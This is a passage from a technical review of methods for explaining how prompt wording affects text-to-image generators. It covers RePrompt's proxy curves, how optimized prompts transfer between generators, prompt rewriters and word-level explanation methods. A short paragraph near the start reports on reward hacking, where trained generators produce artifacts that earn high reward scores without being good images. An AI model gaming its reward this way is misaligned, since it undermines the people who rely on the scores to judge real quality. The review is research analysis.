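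GenEval is no longer a very reliable measure. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces another method for improving generated images, calls it substantially saturated. When GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 of that method's images that GenEval had marked wrong, it judged 190 correct. Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval's errors are worse for newer generators, so they may matter less for FLUX, released in 2024. In Wu and colleagues' human study, 15 people rated 30 examples from 1 to 5, and the average rating for matching the text rose from 3.72 to 4.48. This study was much smaller than Wang and colleagues' but found a much clearer difference. The two methods can't be compared directly, however, because Wu and colleagues mostly tested descriptions of objects rather than accounts of emotional situations.

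*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that image generators trained against a reward learn to produce unrealistic artifacts that still earn high rewards. Wu and colleagues leave the generator unchanged, so their language model can exploit the reward only through its choice of words. The human ratings suggest that the language model did more than exploit the reward.

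Users of the newer method get better pictures of objects, but they lose control over some of the content. Given a request for a bus above a boat, the language model wrote a long scene in which a bus floats magically over a luxury yacht while the passengers carry on as normal. Wu and colleagues list such additions among their method's failures. Unwanted changes can do real damage when the user has a particular picture in mind. In an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image. When GPT-4 rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 without telling users, the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. With either RePrompt method, the user can at least read the new prompt and change it back.

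Users of the newer method also lose the general rules. Wang and colleagues' rubric is short, and anyone can apply it by hand, test it or disagree with it. The newer method gives a written rationale for each prompt, which human judges rated 9.7 out of 10 for correctness. But a sensible rationale isn't evidence that the changes it describes caused the improvement in the picture, and it gives no rule for the next prompt.

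Researchers could still derive such rules from the newer method's training data. Each group in the data contains four scored versions of one prompt. Researchers could describe the versions by readable features, such as whether the text gives every object something to stand on, and fit a proxy to the differences within each group. Every comparison would then be between prompts on the same topic.

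## Whether the explanation holds for the generator and for other generators

RePrompt derived its rules from VQGAN-CLIP's images, and those rules then improved DALL-E 2's images. This result does not establish that the proxy's curves describe both generators. Three questions need separate answers: whether a curve matches the generator whose images trained the proxy, whether it matches another generator, and whether edits based on it improve the images.

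Edits can help even when a curve is wrong. Suppose that adding the emotion's name raises the score by 0.2 standard deviations, adding adjectives raises it by 0.1, and removing nouns lowers it by 0.05. Together the edits raise the score by 0.25, more than adding the emotion's name alone, even though the curve that led to removing nouns was wrong. Conversely, a correct curve for adjectives helps little if the algorithm picks poor ones, like "current" and "advance" in the example about the friend.

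| Question | Evidence that would answer it | RePrompt's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the curve match VQGAN-CLIP? | Change one feature of a text and generate new VQGAN-CLIP images | None for a single feature |
| Does the curve match DALL-E 2? | Make the same change and generate DALL-E 2 images | None for a single feature |
| Do the edits help? | Compare images from edited and original texts | CLIP scores for both generators, human ratings for DALL-E 2 |

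The errors can also add up. If "effect" means the measured change in score when someone edits a feature, then

|curve − effect on DALL-E 2| ≤ |curve − effect on VQGAN-CLIP| + |effect on VQGAN-CLIP − effect on DALL-E 2|

A curve that is wrong for VQGAN-CLIP could still match DALL-E 2, but only if the two errors happened to cancel.

### RePrompt's two tests

Wang and colleagues changed the generator in one test and the texts in the other, but never both. The DALL-E 2 test used texts from EmpatheticDialogues, which was also the source of the proxy's training texts. The other test used VQGAN-CLIP again, with 200 Twitter texts for each of six emotions: sadness, joy, anger, love, surprise and fear.

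The Twitter test comes closer to checking the curves because it keeps the original generator. But like the DALL-E 2 test, it applied all the edits at once. For half of the texts, the 600 expressing joy, surprise or love, there is also little reason to think that a higher CLIP score means a more expressive picture. In the check on Emotion6, the score barely tracked joy and was slightly inaccurate for surprise, and that dataset has no label for love.

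Scores in the Twitter test also differed significantly between emotions. This fits the earlier worry that CLIP is biased towards some emotion words, although the images may really have expressed some emotions better.

The human ratings of DALL-E 2's images are stronger evidence, but only for the third question.

### Is CLIP the reason the rules carried over?

Wang and colleagues assume that their rules worked on DALL-E 2 because both generators rely on CLIP. This is plausible because, if extra nouns dilute the emotion in a prompt's CLIP vector, they should weaken the emotion in both generators' pictures.

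However, the study includes no generator without CLIP, so it can't test the assumption, and its result could also have other explanations. *POET* (2025) describes a language model whose rewritten prompts improved images from both FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, regardless of which of the two it had trained with. The proposed reason is that generators learn from similar collections of images and captions. Another possible reason is that a short prompt that names the emotion helps almost any generator.

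If CLIP is the reason, prompt edits should stop working when the text encoder changes. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP's text encoder, while version 2.1 switched to OpenCLIP, a separately trained counterpart. *VisualPrompter* covers this change in a comparison that tests Promptist, a prompt editor optimized for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 1,060 prompts. The table shows how much Promptist's edits changed each score.

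| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Flux-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (times 100), image against edited prompt | +0.61 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| Share of the original prompt's content in the image (percentage points) | −2.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| Aesthetic score | +0.63 | +0.38 | +0.48 |

The first row fits the shared-encoder explanation, since the gain disappears with the new encoder. But version 2.1 was also trained on larger images, so the encoder may not be the cause. Another prompt editor, BeautifulPrompt, had the same pattern on these three generators. But it raised the CLIP score on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, from 31.83 to 32.10, which sharing an encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't explain.

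In the other rows, Promptist made the pictures more attractive but less faithful to the user's request on all three generators, including the one it was built for. Whether its edits transfer therefore depends on which score is used. RePrompt's rules could likewise transfer for sadness but not joy, or for emotion but not content.

### How well optimized prompts carry over

Researchers have tested whether whole prompts transfer between generators much more often than whether partial dependence curves do. In *ConceptMix++*, Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o improve prompts for DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Playground v2.5 over five rounds, using feedback on the images, and then swapped the prompts between generators. They used 300 prompts at each of seven difficulty levels and generated five images from each prompt.

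Prompts optimized for Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave DALL-E 3 about 85% of the gain it got from prompts optimized for DALL-E 3. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Gan and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3 interprets prompts in a more specialized way. A simpler possible explanation is that a language model rewrites DALL-E 3's prompts before the image model gets them, so the good images came from the rewritten prompts rather than the ones Gan and colleagues optimized.

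They also checked whether the gains depended on a particular scoring model. At the middle level of difficulty, they optimized prompts with a different judge, InternVL3-8B, and kept GPT-4o for the final scores. DALL-E 3 averaged 0.386, compared with 0.419 when they used GPT-4o for both steps and about 0.29 with the original prompts, so most of the gain remained. RePrompt did not check its CLIP scores this way, though its human ratings served a similar purpose.

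Other results point the same way:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, trained a language model to expand short requests into detailed prompts for the generator Qwen-Image-2.1. On four other generators, the larger version of this rewriter raised the overall benchmark score by 3.9 to 8.0 points. On two of them, it also beat the generator's own rewriter.
- *PromptEvolver* (2026) searches for a prompt that reproduces a given picture. Prompts found with FLUX-2-Klein kept their advantage over a vision-language model's baseline prompts on SD3.5-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo.
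- *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) moves prompts written for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to four other models, including Stable Diffusion 3, where they still scored higher than rival methods' prompts.

This seems to conflict with PQPP, in which predictors lost most of their accuracy on another generator. But a predictor stays accurate on another generator only if both generators fail on the same prompts, while a rewritten prompt can help on both if they can use the details it adds. RePrompt's curves are more like the predictors, because they come from comparing the scores of different prompts, so the success of rewritten prompts is weak evidence that the curves would hold for another generator.

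The rewrites that transfer are also very different from RePrompt's. Gan and colleagues give the example of a prompt for four black glass cows and a tiny rose. Their optimized version specifies that the cows should reflect and refract light, that they aren't silhouettes, and that the rose is much smaller and stands apart from them. RePrompt's rule would cut that version's 16 nouns to three.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of detail more systematically. They trained four versions of a smaller rewriter on captions with increasing amounts of information, then gave each the same requests. To measure how informative the rewritten prompts were, they calculated how much easier it was for a vision-language model to predict each prompt when given the image.

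| Prompt | Information measure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Not reported | 54.4 |
| Rewrite, level 1 | 14 | 44.7 |
| Rewrite, level 2 | 41 | 51.4 |
| Rewrite, level 3 | 87 | 55.4 |
| Rewrite, level 4 | 170 | 57.3 |

Rewrites with little information did worse than no rewrite, perhaps because they lost part of the request. This makes "use fewer than four nouns" look like risky advice for a current generator, though it doesn't refute RePrompt's noun curve, since the requests and scores were different and information isn't the same as a noun count.

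### What newer generators do with a prompt

Old rules may fail on newer generators partly because the text encoder has changed. Many newer generators encode prompts with a language model, which handles grammar better than CLIP does. Turning sentences into lists, which may have done little harm with DALL-E 2, could therefore do more harm with a newer generator.

Developers now also often train generators on long, detailed descriptions, so a bare list of words may be unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. They trained one rewriter to imitate detailed captions of well-designed images and another to imitate a language model's ordinary rewrites. The caption-based rewriter scored 61.5, compared with 59.9 for the other, and its prompts were closer to the generator's training captions. However, the captions described better pictures, so the gain may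 come from better ideas about lighting and composition instead of a more familiar style of writing. Better ideas seem the more likely explanation, because the rewriter also improved results on generators whose captions it had never trained on.

Automatic rewriting is probably the biggest problem for a proxy. If *W* is the rewriter and *G* the image model, a prompt *p* produces the image

*G*( *W*(*p*) )

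and a curve fitted to the scores describes *W* and *G* together. A user might cut a prompt from six nouns to three, only for the rewriter to add ten more. The company could also change the rewriter and make the curve obsolete without touching the image model.

Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3 use a language model to add detail to prompts by default. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so researchers can't check what the image model received for longer prompts. Users can turn the rewriter off, though Google warns that the images may get worse. Researchers should turn it off to explain the image model itself, but leave it on if they want to advise ordinary users, who use the system with the rewriter on.

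OpenAI's services have a similar extra layer. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a setup in which a general language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, takes the request and calls the image model as a tool. OpenAI's image responses also include a field for a revised prompt. The newer GPT-Image-2.6 plans the picture before drawing it, and a setting controls how much it plans. In OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, the same prompt for a football team's victory produces a crown on the trophy at the lowest setting and a laurel wreath at the middle one. At the highest setting, the "CHAMPIONS" sign moves from in front of the team to the stands. Any partial dependence plot would therefore need to include the setting used.

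The guide partly agrees with RePrompt. It recommends describing visible details such as materials, lighting and colours, which resembles RePrompt's preference for concrete words. But it treats short prompts, paragraphs and lists of tags as equally good. For some scenes, such as rainy or dimly lit ones, it advises against relying on mood words alone, whereas RePrompt adds a mood word to every prompt. This is the developer's advice rather than a measurement. OpenAI also tells users who switch models to rerun their existing prompts with the same settings and compare the results, so it evidently doesn't assume that prompts will work the same way on a new model.

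The closest thing to a test of RePrompt on a newer generator is *Prompirit* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a small project on emotional images that adds emotion and style modifiers to a user's text. The project page shows DALL-E 3 images from four versions of a text: the original, one edited by the language model LLaMA-2, one edited by RePrompt's method, and one edited by Prompirit. In an evaluation with 100 respondents, Prompirit significantly improved image-emotion alignment and aesthetics. The published abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't say whether RePrompt's edits improved on the original text, which is the comparison that matters here. RePrompt's edits could still work on DALL-E 3 even if Prompirit's work better.

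### Why equally accurate proxies can disagree

Two surrogates fitted to the same data may have different partial dependence curves, because correlated features can substitute for each other in prediction. One should therefore compare surrogates before asking whether a curve transfers.

Suppose half of the texts have many nouns and half have many verbs. Long texts tend to have both, so the two features agree in 90% of texts. Let *a* be 1 for many nouns and *b* be 1 for many verbs, and suppose the true chance of a high score is

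P(high) = 0.55 − 0.05*a* − 0.05*b*

One proxy might use only the nouns, another only the verbs, and a third both.

| Proxy | AUC | Drop in predicted chance from few nouns to many |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | 0.545 | 0.09 |
| Verbs only | 0.545 | 0 |
| Both | 0.550 | 0.05 |

The first two proxies are equally accurate, but one has a steep curve for nouns and the other a flat one, and both curves are wrong. The correct proxy's AUC is only 0.005 higher, which is less than the standard error of an AUC measured on 10,000 texts. Someone who picked a proxy by its AUC could easily end up with a wrong curve.

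Comparing the partial dependence curves from RePrompt's four model types could reveal disagreement between them, but agreement wouldn't be conclusive because all four used the same features. The dependable way to separate the effect of nouns from that of verbs is to remove nouns from a text, keep the verbs, and generate new images.

### Checking a surrogate against the real model

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to check a proxy, although it explains training data and not prompts. It divides credit for a generator's output among the people or organizations whose images trained it. A contributor's share is its Shapley value, the average change in the generator's score when that contributor's images join a subset of the others' images. Computing this exactly would require training a new generator for every subset.

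Lu and colleagues avoid retraining the generator for each subset of contributors by prompting the finished generator with only the labels of the contributors in that subset, such as artists' names. They then fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores of several hundred subsets and compute SHAP values from the trees. They separate the resulting error into the part from fitting the trees and the part from skipping the retraining. Accurate predictions from the trees don't show that the second part is small.

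For 100 subsets, they trained the generators and compared their scores with the shortcut's. They also repeated the training with different random seeds to measure how much two training runs differ. The table gives root-mean-square errors as a share of the range of scores.

| Data | Error of the shortcut | Disagreement between real runs | Minutes per subset, real and shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, small photographs | 0.071 | 0.053 | 234 and 11 |
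| ArtBench, paintings | 0.124 | 0.082 | 129 and 11 |
| Fashion-Product, clothing and accessories | 0.265 | 0.116 | 105 and 35 |

The check revealed that the shortcut is nearly as good as retraining for the small photographs but much worse for the fashion images. The check was slow, since 100 subsets of the small photographs take about 390 hours at that rate. But once it shows that the shortcut works, researchers can use the shortcut for the other subsets.

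Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when someone acts on the explanation. They studied a generator of skin images that showed a false link between a patient's sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21. The SHAP values pointed to one of ten hospitals as the source. When the researchers retrained the generator without that hospital's images, the correlation fell almost to zero. RePrompt includes a similar test, since its edits improved the images the generator produced, but it includes nothing comparable to retraining on 100 subsets.

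Data contributors are easier to check than prompt features because a hospital's images are either in the training data or not, whereas there are many ways to give a prompt three nouns.

### A direct test of a curve

A direct test of the noun curve needs texts that differ in their nouns and as little else as possible:

1. Choose 400 texts with exactly five nouns that the proxy hasn't trained on.
2. Write versions with four, three, two and one nouns, keeping the other words where the grammar allows. Make two versions at each number, with different nouns removed, because the choice of noun matters.
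3. Generate four images from each original and two from each shorter version. That makes 20 images per text and 8,000 in total.
4. Have people rate how well each image expresses the emotion, and compute the CLIP scores as well.
5. For each number of nouns, average the change from the original text.

If *yᵢ*(*s*) is the average score of text *i* with *s* nouns, the measured effect is

D(*s*) = average over texts of [ *yᵢ*(*s*) − *yᵢ*(5) ]

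For RePrompt's proxy, *y* should be the share of images whose CLIP score is above the training mean, since that is what the proxy predicts. The human ratings then show whether a change in CLIP score matters to people.

The analyst should compare D(*s*) with two predictions. The first is the change in the partial dependence curve, PD(*s*) − PD(5). The second comes from recomputing all 20 features for each edited text and rerunning the proxy. If the recomputed predictions match D(*s*) but the curve doesn't, the proxy is right about the edits and the curve is misleading because it holds the other features fixed. If neither matches, the proxy is wrong about the edits, perhaps because it doesn't separate the effect of nouns from the effects of verbs or the text's subject.

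If noise accounts for half of the variance in single images' scores and the edit's true effect varies between texts by 0.3 standard deviations, the standard error of D(*s*) is about 0.03 standard deviations. The test would then clearly detect a true effect of 0.1, or roughly four more above-average images per hundred. Generating several images per version makes the average slightly less precise than using more texts would, but it shows how much the effect differs between texts. The four images from each original also show how much scores vary without any edit.

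For VQGAN-CLIP, the test needs fewer images than the 10,000 that Wang and colleagues generated on a workstation with a single graphics card. *GPT Image 2*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's prices, lists the price of a square image from a current generator as about $0.006 at low quality, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 8,000 images from GPT Image 2 | $48, $424 or $1,688, depending on quality |
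| One human rating per image, at RePrompt's rate | About $670 |
| Checking 3,200 edited texts by hand | About 27 hours, at 30 seconds each |

The whole test would therefore cost roughly $700 to $2,400 and take a few days of someone's time. Repeating it on a second generator would require new images and ratings, but the same texts could be reused. Comparing the two measured curves would then show how much of the effect transfers, regardless of what the proxy predicted.

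## Methods that query or open the generator itself

To test a curve directly, researchers edit prompts, generate new images and compare them with the proxy's predictions. Some methods skip the global proxy and use only such edits to explain the generator, one prompt at a time. Others examine the generator's internal calculations while it makes a single image. All of these methods study the generator more directly than RePrompt's curves do, but their explanations are narrower in scope.

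### Removing words and regenerating

Zeinab Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, explains models that edit a photograph according to an instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The procedure has five steps:

1. Leave out different words to make variants of the instruction, such as "the weather make it snowing" and "Transform the to it".
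2. Edit the same photograph with the full instruction and with each variant.
3. Convert every result into a vector with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and measure its Wasserstein distance from the result of the full instruction.
4. Give each variant a weight, *w* = exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is the distance between its text and the full instruction, and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
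5. Fit a linear model that predicts the image distance from which words are present, counting each variant according to its weight.

A Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For two equally long lists of numbers, it is the average gap after sorting both. The lists (1, 2, 6) and (8, 2, 3) have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so their distance is 1.33. A variant's weight in step 4 falls quickly as its text distance grows, from 0.78 at half of σ to 0.02 at twice σ.

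The coefficients from step 5 are the word scores, and the size of each one shows how much the word matters. If results lie 0.1 from the original when "snowing" is present and 0.6 when it's missing, the coefficient for "snowing" is about −0.5.

Between steps 3 and 4, Dehghani also tests whether each variant's image distance could be noise, and drops the variant if so. This seems unwise because a variant that lacks only "the" probably gives nearly the same picture, and dropping it discards evidence that "the" doesn't matter.

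The thesis tests the scores on three editing models. To measure accuracy, Dehghani marked the keywords in each instruction and computed the chance that a keyword got a higher score than an unmarked word. Fidelity is the share of variance in the image distances that the linear model explains.

| Editing model | AUC over ten instructions | AUC over ten photographs | Variance explained, 64 variants |
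|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.89 | 1.00 | 72% |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.84 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.44 | 0.40 | 13% |

The accuracy test measures agreement with a person's idea of which words should matter. If a model did respond to "the", a correct explanation would score lower. To test stability, Dehghani added "###" to the end of each instruction and compared the important words before and after. The overlap was 0.85 for all three models, including the one whose word scores were worse than guessing, so stable scores can still be wrong.

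The fidelity figures also need some care because they were computed on the variants used to fit the linear model, not on new ones. For Instruct-Pix2Pix, the share fell from 78% with 32 variants to 51% with 256. For Img2Img-Turbo, it varied between 39% and 62% with no clear trend. The seven-word instruction about snow has only 128 possible versions, so one could generate them all and look up the effect of any combination without a linear model.

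Images generated from scratch are harder to explain this way than those from an editing model, which starts from a photograph and keeps most of it unchanged. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, considered a similar approach for Stable Diffusion but found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to a prompt gave very different images. Using the same few seeds for every prompt variant should help.

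SMILE's distances also have no direction, so they show that a word changes the picture but not whether it makes the picture sadder. Replacing the distance with an outcome score, such as image-emotion alignment, would fix this and make SMILE a local version of RePrompt's proxy.

### Replacing words to trace bias

*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2023) uses an outcome with a direction, whether the person in the picture looks male or female. It also replaces words instead of removing them, which avoids broken sentences like "A respected at the hospital". The replacements come from BERT, a language model that can fill in a blank in a sentence. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates one image from each new prompt, and CLIP classifies the person.

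For the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", the results were:

| Word replaced | Share of images classified as female | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | |
| "doctor" | 0.53 | +0.37 |
| "respected" | 0.27 | +0.11 |
| "at" or "the" | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| "a" | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| "hospital" | 0.00 | −0.16 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that "doctor" is the main reason the model draws men. That is probably right, but the smaller effects are doubtful. The shares for replaced words are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 images per word. A share of 0.20 would then have a standard error of about 0.10, so the changes for "respected" and "hospital" could easily be due to chance.

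Word scores of this kind also depend on the replacements, because they compare each word with whatever took its place. BERT's suggestions for "respected" include "female", which changes the outcome directly. It also suggests "nurse" for "doctor", so the score for "doctor" partly reflects how the model draws nurses. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to choose replacements is an open question.

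Replacing one word at a time can also miss an effect completely. For "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every image showed a man, and replacing any single word changed nothing, so all seven words scored zero. When Lin and colleagues also replaced words in pairs, "ceo" and "company" got the largest scores. Several words were each enough to produce a man. The general score, based on Shapley values, covers replacements of up to *r* words at once:

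influence(*i*) = Σ over *S* of [ P*ₛ* − P*ₛ*₊*ᵢ* ] / C(*k* − 1, |*S*|)

P*ₛ* is the share of men when the words in the set *S* are replaced, P*ₛ*₊*ᵢ* is the share when word *i* is replaced too, and *k* is the number of words. *S* runs over all sets of up to *r* − 1 words other than *i*, and C is the number of sets of each size. With seven words, there are 7 edited prompts to sample for single replacements and 28 when pairs are included.

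Finally, Lin and colleagues averaged the scores over 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall". "Nurse", "caring", "sensitive" and "salon" pushed the images towards women, and "doctor", "scientist", "confident" and "rational" pushed them towards men. This is a global explanation built from local ones. Unlike RePrompt's curves, it is based on comparisons between versions of the same prompt, but it covers only the words in the template.

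### Attention heat maps

Attention heat maps need just one image, but they require access to the generator's internals. In Stable Diffusion, the text steers the picture through cross-attention. For each patch of the picture, the network computes a weight for every word:

attention = softmax( *Q K*ᵀ / √*d* )

*Q* holds a vector for each patch, *K* holds one for each word, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The softmax makes the weights for each patch add up to 1. The network computes these weights in many parallel units called heads, in several layers and at every denoising step. Tang and colleagues enlarge all these weights to the size of the picture and add them up to get a heat map for each word.

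They tested the maps on 100 images by checking how well each noun's map matched the object the noun names. The score was the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. For 80 common types of object, the maps scored 65%, compared with 20% for marking the whole image and 81% to 84% for models trained to outline those objects. People also rated maps for 2,800 words. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numbers and adverbs scored closer to "fair".

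This is decent evidence that the maps locate objects, but not that a word caused a property of the picture, such as its mood. In an example from *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion drew the cat from a prompt but left out the frog, and the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. The map was therefore misleading when a user would most want an explanation. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses Tang and colleagues' maps as its baseline, but treats them as a useful signal rather than a true outline of objects.

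In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) average the attention maps from only the heads that respond most to a chosen concept. On 100 pictures of animals, using 30 of the 128 heads raised the best overlap from 75% to 78%. They picked the number 30 on the same kind of pictures, and with 20 heads the best result was slightly worse than with all of them. Their more interesting example is a prompt about a mouse and other office objects, for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The heads for animals highlighted the animal and the heads for electronics highlighted the computer mouse, showing that the generator had used both meanings of the word.

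Tang and colleagues also found that the maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they describe, and that changing only the adjective altered the whole scene, even with the layout held fixed. This bears on RePrompt's rules because it suggests one reason why adding adjectives might change the mood of a picture. However, the finding comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, and RePrompt used two other generators.

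### Relevance propagation and DiffusionPID

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output to the words of the prompt. At each layer, it divides a relevance score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* (Auman, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) introduces a website that shows the results. The method needs the network's weights and more than 500 stored sets of internal values for one image.

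The evidence for this method is thin. In the main example, "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the scores for "cat" and "sitting" rose during generation, while "window" ended up with little relevance even though the picture showed a window. Removing "window" and generating again would test whether that low score is right, but Auman and colleagues report no such test. They asked 35 users how much they liked the website and how well they felt they understood Stable Diffusion. The ratings of understanding rose from 1.97 to 3.83 out of 5, but people can also feel that they understand a model better after seeing a wrong explanation.

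Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, ask how two phrases in a prompt work together. They first measure how much information a phrase *y* carries about an image *x*. To do so, they add noise to the image and have the network estimate that noise with and without the phrase. The larger the gap between the estimates, the more the phrase matters:

*i*(*y*; *x*) = ½ ∫ E ‖ ε̂(*x*_α) − ε̂(*x*_α | *y*) ‖² dα

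Here *x*_α is the image at noise level α, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The information from two phrases together then splits into four parts:

*i*(*y*₁, *y*₂; *x*) = redundancy + unique part of *y*₁ + unique part of *y*₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information that two phrases share, and synergy is the information that they provide only in combination. If "bat" carries 3 units of information, "baseball" carries 4, and the two share 2, then 1 unit is unique to "bat" and 2 are unique to "baseball". If together they carry 9 units, the remaining 4 are synergy. Dewan and colleagues found high synergy between these two words in "He swung a baseball bat", because "baseball" determines which kind of bat the model draws. For a prompt about a "mole" among coworkers, the model drew the animal, and the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low.

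High redundancy can explain why an object is missing from an image. Given a prompt for two similar things, such as a pizza and a sandwich, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only one, and the redundancy map showed high values over it. The model seemed to treat the two words as names for the same thing.

Dewan and colleagues also checked their maps by editing prompts, so their evidence is better than the evidence for relevance propagation. In one example, the method marked "mouse" as redundant beside "laptop". Removing "mouse" barely changed the picture, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. The attention map for "mouse" was strong, which would have suggested that the word mattered. However, a few examples aren't enough to establish how often the method is right.

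They also applied the method to 188 occupations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the redundancy of "doctor" was 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female". Lin and colleagues found the same association in an earlier version of Stable Diffusion using an entirely different method, which makes both results more believable.

The method handles only two phrases at a time, and Dewan and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to closed models. Attention maps and relevance propagation are also hard to apply to closed models, because a company that sells images through a website doesn't normally provide its network's internal values. For open models, *DreamReader* (2026) offers a toolkit that combines attention maps with interventions, such as setting an internal feature to zero to test whether it has a causal role.

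### What people prefer and what they understand

An explanation can describe the generator accurately without helping the people who read it. In *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models*, Evirgen (2023) tested four types of explanation on people with little experience of image generators. The four types came from interviews with eight regular users, who all worked out the effects of keywords by adding or removing them. Two of the eight were wary of surrogate models because such models add another layer of uncertainty.

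- The redacted prompt removes random keywords until the picture changes substantially, then shows both pictures.
- The keyword heat map shows the average attention for each keyword.
- The keyword regression describes the picture as a weighted mix of its keywords. It represents each keyword by the average vector of 20 related pictures from a large collection, fits the new picture's vector as a sum of these, and reports the weights.
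- The image gallery shows existing pictures whose prompts contain the keyword and resemble the original prompt.

The regression is a surrogate, but unlike SMILE, it never edits the prompt. Evirgen subtracts the smallest coefficient from all the coefficients, then scales the results to add up to 1, so the weakest keyword always gets a weight of zero, however much it contributes.

The 473 participants did three tasks online. In the first, they chose between two explanations. In the second, they answered a two-option question about an explanation, such as matching two heat maps to two keywords or telling the real regression weights from random ones. Guessing would give 50% correct. They also rated their confidence in their answers. In the third, they chose between sets of one to four explanations.

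| Explanation | Chosen when offered | Correct answers | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image gallery | 83.7% | 78.8% | 8.6 |
| Heat map | 45.9% | 65.9% | 7.8 |
| Regression | 44.4% | 59.9% | 5.1 |
| Redacted prompt | 26.0% | 65.2% | 4.7 |

People liked redacted prompts least, but they answered questions about them correctly as often as questions about heat maps. They felt far more confident about the heat maps. Evirgen scaled confidence so that 0 meant 50% correct and 10 meant 100%. On that scale, people expected to get 89% of the heat-map questions right, 23 percentage points more than they did. They were overconfident about all four types of explanation, but most overconfident about heat maps. Evirgen warns against ranking the explanations by how many questions people answered correctly, because the questions differed in difficulty.

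Keywords that affect the whole picture, such as "oil painting", were harder to understand than those that affect one part, such as "cat". With heat maps, people got 61% right for the first kind and 84% for the second. Heat maps are therefore probably less useful for explaining moods, which usually involve the whole picture.

People preferred two explanations to more or fewer, and their favourite pair was the gallery and the regression. Evirgen didn't test partial dependence plots, but this result suggests that people would prefer a curve with example pictures next to it. The study also didn't test whether the explanations described the generator accurately or helped anyone write better prompts. A gallery could be popular and easy to read while showing effects that come from other words in the prompts.

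### Choosing between a local method and a global proxy

| Method | Images needed | Access needed | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global proxy, as in RePrompt | 10,000, once | Prompts and images | Average patterns over many prompts |
| SMILE | About 30 to 60 per instruction and photograph | Prompts and images | The words of one instruction |
| Word replacement | Probably 15 per replaced word | Prompts and images | The words of one prompt, or averages over a set |
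| Attention heat maps | 1 | The network's internal values | Where each word acts in one image |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | Internal values and weights | The words behind one image |
| DiffusionPID | 1, plus many extra noise estimates | The network itself | How two phrases interact in one image |

For a single prompt, a local method takes far less computation than a global proxy. With 60 variants, SMILE took about 20 minutes on Instruct-Pix2Pix, roughly three minutes more than a similar method that uses simpler distances. But a local method has to generate new images for every prompt. Explaining only about 167 prompts, at 60 images each, would take as many images as the 10,000 behind RePrompt's proxy.

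Only the global proxy directly gives a range such as "fewer than four nouns". The local methods score each word already in the prompt, so a user can learn from them that "suitcase" weakens the picture, but not how many nouns the next prompt should have. A rule about nouns, however, doesn't show which noun to delete. One of the experts Evirgen interviewed complained that a phrase that works in one prompt may not work in another, which is a problem for any global rule.

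Someone with one disappointing picture should therefore start by removing or replacing words, which works even with a closed generator. If an object is missing from an open model's picture, DiffusionPID is more informative than a heat map because it can show that the model has merged two words. Heat maps are best for finding where an object or a double meaning ended up. A global proxy suits someone who wants general advice for many prompts or a shortlist of features to test. Its results still need checking on edited prompts, and local methods are well suited to this.

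### Checking a curve with word scores

Suppose the curve says that scores fall as texts go from three nouns to five. To check this, take 100 texts with five nouns each, and write all 32 versions of each text that keep or drop each noun. Generate one image per version, or 3,200 in total, and score how well each matches the text's emotion. Then fit a linear model to each text separately:

*y* = θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + θ₂*z*₂ + … + θ₅*z*₅

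Here *y* is the outcome score, and *z*₁ to *z*₅ are 1 if the noun is present and 0 if not. Each θ is one noun's score, and a negative value means the noun weakens the emotion. Averaging *y* over the images with five nouns, four nouns and so on also gives a measured curve for each text, which can be compared with the proxy's individual curve. The test in the previous section measures the average effect of having fewer nouns, and this design also shows which nouns are responsible for it.

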